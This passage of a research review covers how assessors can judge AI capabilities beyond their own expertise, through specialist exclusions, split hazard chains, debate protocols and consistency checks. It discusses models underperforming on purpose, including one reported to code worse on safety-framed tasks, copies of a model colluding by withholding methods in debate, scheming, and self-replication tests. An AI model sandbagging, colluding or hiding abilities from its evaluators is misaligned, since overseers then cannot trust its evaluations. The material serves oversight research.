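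The estimate is valid only if the option is chosen at random. If specialists instead chose to rule out the option that looked most absurd, the model would rarely pick it and would seem more accurate than it is. Each question also needs exactly one right answer among its options, and specialists must be correct when they rule an option out, which is the hardest condition to meet above the assessors' level. If specialists fail to recognise the correct answer in their own field 10% of the time, then with four options, about 3.2% of the options they rule out are correct. A perfect model picks every one of these, and the formula puts its accuracy at 90% because it counts the specialists' errors as the model's.

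Exclusions are also needed in large numbers. To match the precision of 100 correct answers, an assessor needs

100 × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

exclusions. That comes to 386 for a model with 70% accuracy and four options, but 7,100 for a model with 20% accuracy and 16 options.

Yin and colleagues checked the estimate on benchmarks with known answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-5-nano scored 78.0% against the full answer key. Estimates from 300 exclusions averaged 77.0% over three runs but had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for estimates from 300 correct answers. Estimates that combined both averaged 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The method did worse on Japanese financial reports, which the model had to sort into 16 industries. Exclusions alone gave an accuracy of 10.8%, and correct answers gave 19.4%. On a set more than six times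 as large, they gave 26.6% and 21.7%.

The researchers generated the "yes" and "no" answers from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the results support the arithmetic but don't show how often a real cardiologist would rule out a heart disease that the patient has. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate as a score for software that designs AI agents, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. An assessor might similarly use the estimate for elicitation, where she otherwise has no reliable score for work above her level.

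This method extends what an assessor can judge from one specialist's knowledge to the specialists' combined knowledge. It goes no further, because someone has to write a list of options that includes the right one. If the right answer were a threat that nobody had imagined, the specialists would correctly rule out every option on the list and still miss the threat.

### Splitting the hazard

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises assessors to test capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, such as those that remove a bottleneck or let an attack grow in scale. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical attack chains, including phishing and denial of service. They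 used expert interviews and records of past breaches to estimate which stages require the most resources from attackers, and assembled 50 challenges focused on those stages. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of the 50.

AISI's *RepliBench* divides autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, into four capabilities and tests them with 86 tasks. Five leading models of the time completed many of the tasks but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. It based this conclusion on the steps they failed, so a high average score on the other steps would not have changed it.

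Converting scores on steps into a risk for the whole chain takes some care. Suppose an attack has five steps and the model completes each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole chain with probability

0.8⁵ = 33%

Now suppose that the attacker can see at once whether a step has worked, and can try each step up to three times. The probability becomes

(1 − 0.2³)⁵ = 96%

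If the attacker can see a failure only at the end, three tries at the whole chain give a 70% chance of success. The same test scores can therefore be consistent with a chain that usually fails or one that almost always works, depending on how soon the attacker notices a mistake.

The steps may not be independent either. If the model always succeeds or fails at all five together, a single try at the chain works 80% of the time. If its failures never coincide, every try could fail at one step or another. To claim that a model can carry out the attack, an assessor needs evidence that it can do every step and combine them. She can claim that it can't if she finds one step that every attack must include and that the model reliably fails. Splitting the hazard is therefore attractive when a model is stronger than its assessors, because she can make this argument by understanding that one step, even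 if she doesn't understand the other four.

"Reliably" is a demanding standard here, because an attacker can repeat cheap attempts. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives an example in which each run costs $1 and 1% of runs succeed, so a success costs about $100 on average.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates which success rates remain plausible when a model fails every test of a task's steps. It uses a Google DeepMind evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models attempted a four-step task. The evaluators started each model from a prepared position at the beginning of each step, ten times per step, and each failed all 40 of its runs. A model with an 8.8% chance of success at every step would still fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time, so the results can't rule out such a model at 97.5% confidence.

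Suppose an assessor wants the risk that the model completes the chain to be at most 1%. If every failure sends an attacker back to the beginning, the record supports that limit for up to 169 attempts at single steps, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the attacker keeps his progress after a failure, the record supports it for only 10 attempts. An assessor therefore needs to know how much progress a failure would erase in the real hazard. A mistake may ruin weeks of laboratory work, but someone attacking a network can often keep the access he has already gained.

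These figures also assume that the model never does better at a step than it would from the prepared position, whatever has happened before. This assumption can fail when success at different steps has a shared cause. If two steps each succeed 9% of the time and are independent, both succeed 0.8% of the time, but if both depend on the same piece of knowledge, that figure can be as high as 9%. The calculation also assumes that the model cannot bypass a step.

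### Who writes the list?

The assessor chooses the steps, and a stronger model may find a route that avoids the bottleneck she tested. Rodriguez and colleagues drew their stages from known attacks and ranked them by the resources they require from human attackers, so their stages would not include a route that nobody has used. On the Zero Energy range, two OpenAI models found a route that the designers had not planned.

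Even in ordinary tests, a fixed sequence of steps can make a model look weaker than it is. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark and colleagues (2024) examined a method for estimating a model's success on a long task from its success at each milestone. The estimates were lower than the true success rates on many real-world tasks. They attribute this to the method's constraining assumptions.

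A step assumed to be necessary may also turn out not to be. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. According to the company, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked enough of at least one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders looked for counterexamples. Two earlier software failures did serious damage without any stealth. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

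Both accidents show that one approved change can be enough to cause severe harm. Because they were accidents, they don't prove that a saboteur could have got such a change approved without hiding his intentions. The company's case for requiring exceptional stealth was a short comparison with human employees, which is weak support for a step the whole argument depends on.

More testing of the listed routes can't make up for a missing one. Let *p₁* to *pₙ* be the probabilities that the model can complete each of *n* listed routes, and *u* the probability that it can complete some route that is not on the list. The probability that it can cause the harm is at most

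p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u

Suppose tests bring each of four listed routes down to 0.5%, and *u* is 10%. The limit is then 12%, and further testing of those four routes cannot bring it below 10%.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. These categories cover every attack by definition, since any attack that doesn't resemble a known one counts as novel. For conventional attacks, a developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests the model on at least the easiest of them. The reasoning is that a model that fails at the easiest attacks is unlikely to manage harder ones. This is a good argument about a weak model whose abilities resemble a person's, but "easiest" means easiest for people. A strong model can fail at something a trained beginner can do, such as passing an identity check, and still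 succeed at something no expert can do.

A physical constraint supports an inability argument only if it applies to every route, and the assessor needs to know the routes to say whether it does. Physical constraints are therefore a less firm basis than they seem, even though they can also apply to routes that nobody has thought of. For example, a computer that tried a trillion random 128-bit encryption keys a second would take about five billion billion years on average to find the right one, and if the cipher has no flaw, intelligence can't shorten the search. But an attacker who steals the key from its owner doesn't need to search.

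In biology the claim is more plausible, since every route to a physical weapon requires someone to obtain and handle materials. But part of the difficulty is acquiring the necessary skill, which a model may be able to teach. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than the internet alone did. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI. Materials are still needed, so governments and suppliers can protect people by controlling access to them. However, an argument that relies on those controls is about who can get the materials rather than what the model is unable to do.

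Outside reviewers can add pathways to harm that the developer missed. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument recommend that reviewers draw up their own list and compare it with the developer's. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many pathways are missing from both lists. If a developer lists 20 pathways and reviewers independently list 15, of which 12 are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Between them they have found 23, so about two are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. The method misses animals that never enter a trap, and here it would miss pathways that neither team could have thought of.

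For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on monitoring after release, with a plan to revise the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. The assessor then only has to recognise an attack's effects, rather than foresee how it would be carried out. They warn that this could fail because harm might spread faster than anyone can respond, or because a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, because other people already have copies.

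## Can a debate between models show a weaker judge what a model can do?

When an assessor splits a question into parts, somebody has to decide which parts to examine. In a debate, an opposing model decides, and it wins by choosing the weakest part. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. An assessor could use it to judge a plan that she could not have written herself. She might also try to use it to settle whether a model can do something at all, but that is harder.

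### How a debate works

In the debate Irving and colleagues describe, two models receive the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting a mistake pass.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might change sides after each statement, so the debate should end only when the losing side can say nothing more that could change the judge's mind.

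The debate leaves out almost everything else about the two places, because each side pursues only the objection most likely to win. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but if two equally strong programs play on from that move, the novice can count the score at the end. Debate works this way only if, in the paper's words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The researchers think experiments are needed to find out whether that is true.

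A short debate can also test a very long argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 1,048,576, which is one too many. Checking her total directly would mean testing more than a million numbers. In the debate, Alice has to say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If she gives the correct figure, 43,390, she must claim 38,636 for the upper half, which actually contains 38,635. Bob disputes the count for the upper half, Alice splits that count in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left after 20 halvings. Alice's claim about whether that number is prime is false, and the judge can show this by testing that one number.

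The same procedure works for other arguments of about a million steps if Alice can state the position at the halfway point. It fails when the steps involve chance. Alice could then choose the chance outcome at each step so that no single step looks suspicious, although the final result is extremely unlikely. This matters for predictions about laboratory work, where chance affects many steps.

### The theorem and perfect play

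Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out how far debate could extend a judge's reach. A judge without help can answer only questions that the judge can solve. If one model proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can deal with problems in NP, such as finding the delivery driver a short enough round trip. A debate adds replies, replies to those replies, and so on. Alice has a winning strategy if

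∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here *q* is the question and H is the judge's decision, which is 1 if Alice wins. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until the judge decides for her. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

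Debate should appeal to assessors because it seems to offer a way to prove negative claims. If the driver reports that no round trip is short enough, her opponent's failure to produce a short one proves her right only if he would always find one that exists. The theorem guarantees this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

Real models make mistakes, and Bob has to choose the right half 20 times in a row to expose Alice's false count. If he gets each choice right 99% of the time, he reaches the false claim in 82% of debates. At 90% accuracy he reaches it in 12%, and if he guesses at random, he reaches it about once in a million debates.

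### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. The researchers changed the rules to stop tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as using an ambiguous word and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. Under a rule called cross-examination, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. A debater who hasn't settled on one meaning is then likely to contradict the copy.

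The researchers found no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", their term for long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater uses a test that proves the number has prime factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors lie. She can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her proof.

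A judge might still see through this example, because the two arguments look so different. On the physics questions, Barnes and Christiano could construct dishonest arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. The dishonest debater repeatedly adds a relevant-sounding claim that would probably be true if his answer were right, but has only about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. Eventually he is either defending something true or has enough false premises to support almost any conclusion.

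Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if they could find its flaws by checking steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check 50 of them. If a single bad step makes the conclusion false, the judge will miss it 95% of the time. If it takes at least 100 bad steps to make the conclusion false, the judge will find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Judges can therefore trust a long argument if its conclusion would hold despite many errors, but not if it depends on every step.

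Experts also know things that they can't turn into such an argument. A virologist who has seen many similar procedures fail may have good reason to be 90% sure that a new one will fail too, but be unable to write down steps of reasoning that a layperson could verify. A model that outperforms virologists may have even more knowledge of this kind, so it could lose the debate even when it is honest and right.

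### Guarantees for debaters with limited computing

Two later protocols, or sets of rules, drop the assumption that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does this by requiring Alice to write out her complete argument. Bob then points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find an error by redoing the steps one at a time, so Alice can't hide it behind a problem that neither of them can solve. The honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing power, even against a liar with an unlimited amount. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The proof covers cases in which Alice proposes her own solution and then argues for it.

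This guarantee holds only for arguments that patient people could check in full. Some steps also require a judgement on which reasonable people differ. In the paper's example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because she estimates that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The protocol works well only if small changes in such judgements can't add up to a large change in the conclusion.

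A constant number of judgements can still be large. In the mildest case, the formula in the published protocol calls for almost 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. The proof needs that many, but a practical version would presumably use far fewer. A more serious limitation is that the raters must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong about some group of questions, and specialists judging work above their level may well be wrong in this way.

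Writing out a complete argument can take a great deal of work, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to examining only part of it. In its protocol, one model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the last level, a human judges what is left. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low, and larger errors bring larger rewards.

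The estimator can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model knows which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims at the next level, the error there is about one percentage point.

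An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer all its subclaims and its argument is stable. Stability means that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels. With three levels and a ρ of 4, it is 1/256 of a point.

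The estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low even when the argument is unstable, using computing power comparable to the prover's. But the computation it needs grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim at a level, so the prover must split each claim into only a few subclaims. When an honest prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a true claim. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

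The guarantee also concerns averages over many questions. It means that the rewards encourage correct answers, but the judge can still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. The guarantee is therefore more useful to a developer who trains a model on thousands of debates than to an assessor who needs to know whether one model has a specific dangerous ability.

### Experiments with weaker judges

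Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two programs saw the whole picture, and each argued for a different digit by revealing one pixel at a time. With six pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the dishonest program had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Without that rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of debates with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

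These debaters could select misleading pixels but could not invent any, whereas debaters who use words can invent claims. Their advantage over the judge also came only from seeing more, not from reasoning better. Many later experiments with language models copied this design by hiding a text from the judge. In 2024, studies by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues found that hearing from a stronger model can make a judge more accurate. Language models were far weaker then, so these studies are mainly of historical interest.

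*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested how debate results depend on the strength of the judge and the debaters, using 13 language models and 20 questions from each of four datasets. Debaters defended assigned answers over three rounds, and the judge chose between them without seeing the source text. On questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. On another dataset, the strength of the judge and the debaters had little effect.

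The researchers used these results to predict what happens as the gap between the overseer and the overseen model grows. They measured strength in Elo points, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. They also allowed a chain of models to fill the gap, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, they predicted that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in three other oversight games. Debate's higher figure is largely due to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time.

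Engels and colleagues extrapolated this figure, because their strongest model was only 274 points above their weakest and they could not test a gap of 400. The prediction assumes that the straight lines they fitted to the data continue beyond that range. It is a reason to doubt that debate will work across a large gap, but not good evidence of the exact gap at which debate stops working.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. Compared with hearing from only one model, debate helped the judge if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In two pairings that showed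 no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once a critic was involved.

In that study, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The experiment therefore supports using a second opinion more than it supports the long exchanges that give debate its theoretical power. The paper recommends testing in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The first test requires known answers, so for hazardous work above their level, assessors would have to test on harmless problems and assume that the result carries over.

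The weakest judges may do better when models cooperate than when they compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to verify an agreed solution than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. However, if both models share a mistake or withhold the same fact, the method gives neither an incentive to expose it.

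Human judges may also respond differently to debate than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with model judges, on scientific and technological discoveries that require expertise to judge. Overall, debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker models do so, though results varied between models. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. Neither change is strong evidence by itself. If debate had no effect, about two of 40 such experiments would still show a change as statistically significant as GPT-5.2's.

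### Debating what a model can do

None of these experiments used questions about a model's ability. An assessor could instead ask two models to debate whether model M can plan a difficult experiment. The side arguing "yes" can present a plan, the side arguing "no" can attack one of its steps, and the judge can examine that step. Debate would be most useful in biology, where the assessor often can't safely test the plan.

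The "yes" side also has to show that M can produce the plan. A sound plan devised by another model or a human expert is evidence of their ability, not M's. The simplest solution is for M to write the plan in a recorded session before the debate, while the assessors note every tool and hint it receives. A sound plan then sets a lower bound on what M can do with that help.

The "no" side cannot show the judge anything comparable. It can refute the plans that the "yes" side offers, but refuting five plans shows only that those five fail. If the "yes" side played perfectly, it would produce a working method whenever M had one, so its failure would prove that M had none. With real debaters, a "no" verdict is only as reliable as the "yes" side's search for a working method.

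Debate can help assessors recognise a good idea without helping them find one. Suppose debate helped the two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra recognise nearly every good idea they were shown. If a capable model offered its good ideas in only 30% of debates, the experts would still miss its ability in about 70% of them.

The theory has the same gap. The main results for prover-estimator debate cover questions where people could check a proof of the correct answer, whether it is "yes" or "no". The claim that M can't do something usually has no such proof. Even when the "no" side has a list of routes to argue about, its argument is unstable. If it lists 20 routes and has a 1% chance of being wrong about each, the claim that all 20 fail could be wrong up to 20% of the time. That makes ρ equal to 20, the maximum for 20 subclaims. With three levels, an honest prover's guaranteed reward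 would fall to 1/160,000 of a point, which is too small to help much in training.

A true claim that at least one of 20 methods works has a ρ of only 1, because it would be false only if every working method failed. Each method still works only if several steps all succeed, so the argument for "yes" can be fragile too. But the "yes" side can list every step of its method, whereas nobody can be sure of having listed every method.

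### Who should argue "yes"?

If the debater arguing "yes" is weaker than M, it may overlook methods that M would find. Irving and colleagues require debaters to be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. In a debate about ability, the judge can err even if neither debater lies. The weak "yes" side presents the best method it knows, the "no" side correctly refutes it, and the judge wrongly concludes that M lacks the ability.

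M is the obvious choice to argue "yes", but it may not argue as well as it can. GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when OpenAI presented them as safety research. M might also avoid the debate, because the original rules let both debaters choose their answers and two copies of M could both answer "no". An assessor can assign one copy to argue "yes", but she can't be sure that it makes a full effort.

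In an ordinary debate, each debater gains by exposing what the other conceals. This incentive can fail when two copies of a model debate whether it can do a task. The copy arguing "no" gains by exposing flaws in a proposed method, but if the copy arguing "yes" withholds a method that works, the "no" copy wins by keeping quiet about it. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. That would help here only if the "no" copy had a reason to report that its opponent was holding back. An assessor could reward such reports separately, but she would need a way to check them.

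The best reply is that training could make M try harder. If the developer rewards M whenever its "yes" side wins, M should learn to present its strongest methods, much as Go programs become stronger by playing against themselves. This is a more powerful form of elicitation than asking M to do its best. But training can reinforce only what a model tries, so if M never presents its strongest method, it will never be rewarded for doing so. M may also learn to persuade the judge instead of finding plans that work.

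A model that has learned to win these debates has also practised finding and defending dangerous methods, so the developer would have to protect it more strictly than the original. Assessors could instead train M to argue "yes" about harmless tasks and hope that it tries as hard on hazardous ones, but they would not know whether it did.

### Honesty in place of inability

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses debate to support the claim that a model will not cause serious harm "despite being able to do so". This claim is about how the model would behave rather than what it is able to do, so the safety case can't replace an inability argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the sketch as a combination of theory and experiment that still has many gaps.

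Debate might still help indirectly. If training by debate made M honest, an assessor could ask M whether it can do something. But an honest model may not know, especially if the answer depends on tools it has never used. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it. M's most honest answer about an ability it has never tried might be that it cannot rule the ability out, which is what developers already say when their tests are inconclusive.

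New tools can also make an old verdict obsolete. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on AI safety cases for concentrating on justifying a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries consider hazards throughout a system's life. A debate held before release tests only the methods that the "yes" side can find at that time, so assessors would have to repeat it whenever users gained substantially better tools.

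### Keeping the argument secret

An honest debate about whether a model has a hazardous ability may have to include dangerous information, because the "yes" side wins by presenting a method that works. If the "no" side explains exactly why a step fails, it also tells a reader what to fix, so even a debate that ends in "no" may produce a better plan than the one it started with.

Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could warn about a harmful answer while most of the answer stays hidden. In a debate that repeatedly halves the argument, the judge sees only a small part of it. But the debaters tend to end up at the most contested step, which may be the one an attacker would most want explained. Doubly-efficient debate creates a greater risk because it requires the whole argument to be written out. Assessors would therefore need a secure system and a few trusted specialists as judges,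 and the public would probably learn only the verdict.

Assessors could first try the procedure on harmless tasks with an older model whose abilities researchers have already tested thoroughly. Suppose there are 100 tasks and the model can do half of them. The debates end in "yes" for 30 of the tasks it can do and for two of those it can't. A verdict of "yes" would be right 94% of the time, but a verdict of "no" only 71% of the time. Assessors would also learn how often the "yes" side failed to find an ability the model had. That error rate might be higher for a newer model, whose best methods its assessors have never seen.

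## What do consistency checks and comparisons between models reveal without an answer key?

A consistency check requires less of an assessor than judging a debate, which involves deciding whether at least one disputed step is true. The assessor only has to notice that two answers cannot both be right. For example, rotating a chess position without pawns does not change either player's chance of winning. If a program gives a player a 70% chance before the rotation and 30% after it, a novice can tell that at least one figure is badly wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing models this way in fields where nobody may know the right answers.

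A check pairs a relation between questions, P, with a relation Q that the correct answers must then satisfy. A model f is consistent if, for all questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the chess example, P holds when one position is a rotation of the other, and Q holds when the two evaluations are equal. The assessor must be able to verify both relations, but she doesn't need to know the correct evaluation of either position.

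### Checks in chess, forecasting and law

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They took 400,000 positions from a database of games and generated 200,000 more without pawns. Ratings that should have matched differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases after a rotation or reflection of the board, in 0.2% after the move Leela recommended, and in 0.05% after the only legal move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after Black made the recommended move.

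Giving the program eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A low failure rate may therefore mean only that the assessor didn't look hard enough.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

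| What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move only in the possible direction (a sprint record cannot get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When researchers told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, the rate of strong consistency violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions. Improving on one check therefore doesn't guarantee improvement on another.

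In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail at first but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. These models are long out of date, but the logic of the tests applies to any model.

### What a contradiction proves

Suppose an assessor asks a model 100 yes/no questions and also asks the opposite of each, and the model contradicts itself on 20 of the 100 pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong. In each of the other 80 pairs, the two answers are either both right or both wrong. If *c* is the share of contradictory pairs, then

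c/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − c/2

Here the model's accuracy is between 10% and 90%. If it never contradicts itself, *c* is 0 and its accuracy could be from 0% to 100%, because a model that gets every question wrong also passes the check.

More varied checks catch some of these errors. Suppose a candidate wins an election by three points. A model that reversed every correct answer would answer "no" when asked whether she wins by at least one point and "yes" when asked whether she wins by at least five. These answers contradict each other, so a check on nested questions would expose the error. But a model that predicted a six-point win would pass both checks and still be wrong about the five-point question. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no violations does not show that a model has no faults.

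Disagreement between two models that answer the same questions can show that at least one of them is making errors, even without an answer key. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact to build alarms. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on at most 20% of yes/no questions, so if they disagree on 30%, at least one of them is less than 90% accurate. If they agree on everything, the assessor can't rule out any level of accuracy.

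### Why an unreliable model can still be dangerous

The 90% ceiling applies to the answers the model gave and is weak evidence of what the model can do. A developer who cited it in an inability argument would be confusing reliability with ability. For example, Leela's ratings shifted by more than 0.05 in about a fifth of the rotated positions, yet the program still beats every human player.

Users can also work around unreliability. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from nine attempts is right 98% of the time. An attacker who can see whether an exploit works can keep trying until one does. Contradictions are therefore a reason not to rely on a model's advice, but they don't show that the model is harmless.

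Consistent answers don't rule out deliberate underperformance. A model hiding its knowledge could answer as a less informed specialist would, and such a specialist can be wrong without contradicting herself. Consistency checks might still catch clumsier concealment. If a model denies a fact when asked directly but relies on it in a harmless calculation that the assessor can check, the calculation shows that the model could use the fact all along.

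### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Consistency would be more useful if it predicted accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten checks and a measure borrowed from betting. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a bettor can sell the forecaster a bet on each that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if that candidate wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

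Across the models tested, less consistent forecasters generally had worse Brier scores, but the strength of the link depended on the check. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms. For a check on opposites, it was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles. Part of the link exists because more capable models do better at most things. Error rates on a general-knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets of questions.

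Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the adjustment targeted, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, even though those forecasts are useless.

Newer models pass the simplest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of the models it tested on two basic measures. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, set seven recent models a harder test, in which they had to infer something hidden. A model might read a news source's record and estimate the chance that its latest report is true. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that the source is careful and the chance that the report is true in either case. If it thinks the source is careful with a probability of 60%, and that the report is true with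 a probability of 90% from a careful source and 40% from a careless one, its direct answer should be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%

The answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own implied answers by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Within every model, larger inconsistencies tended to come with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). An assessor without an answer key could therefore use inconsistency to choose which answers most need checking.

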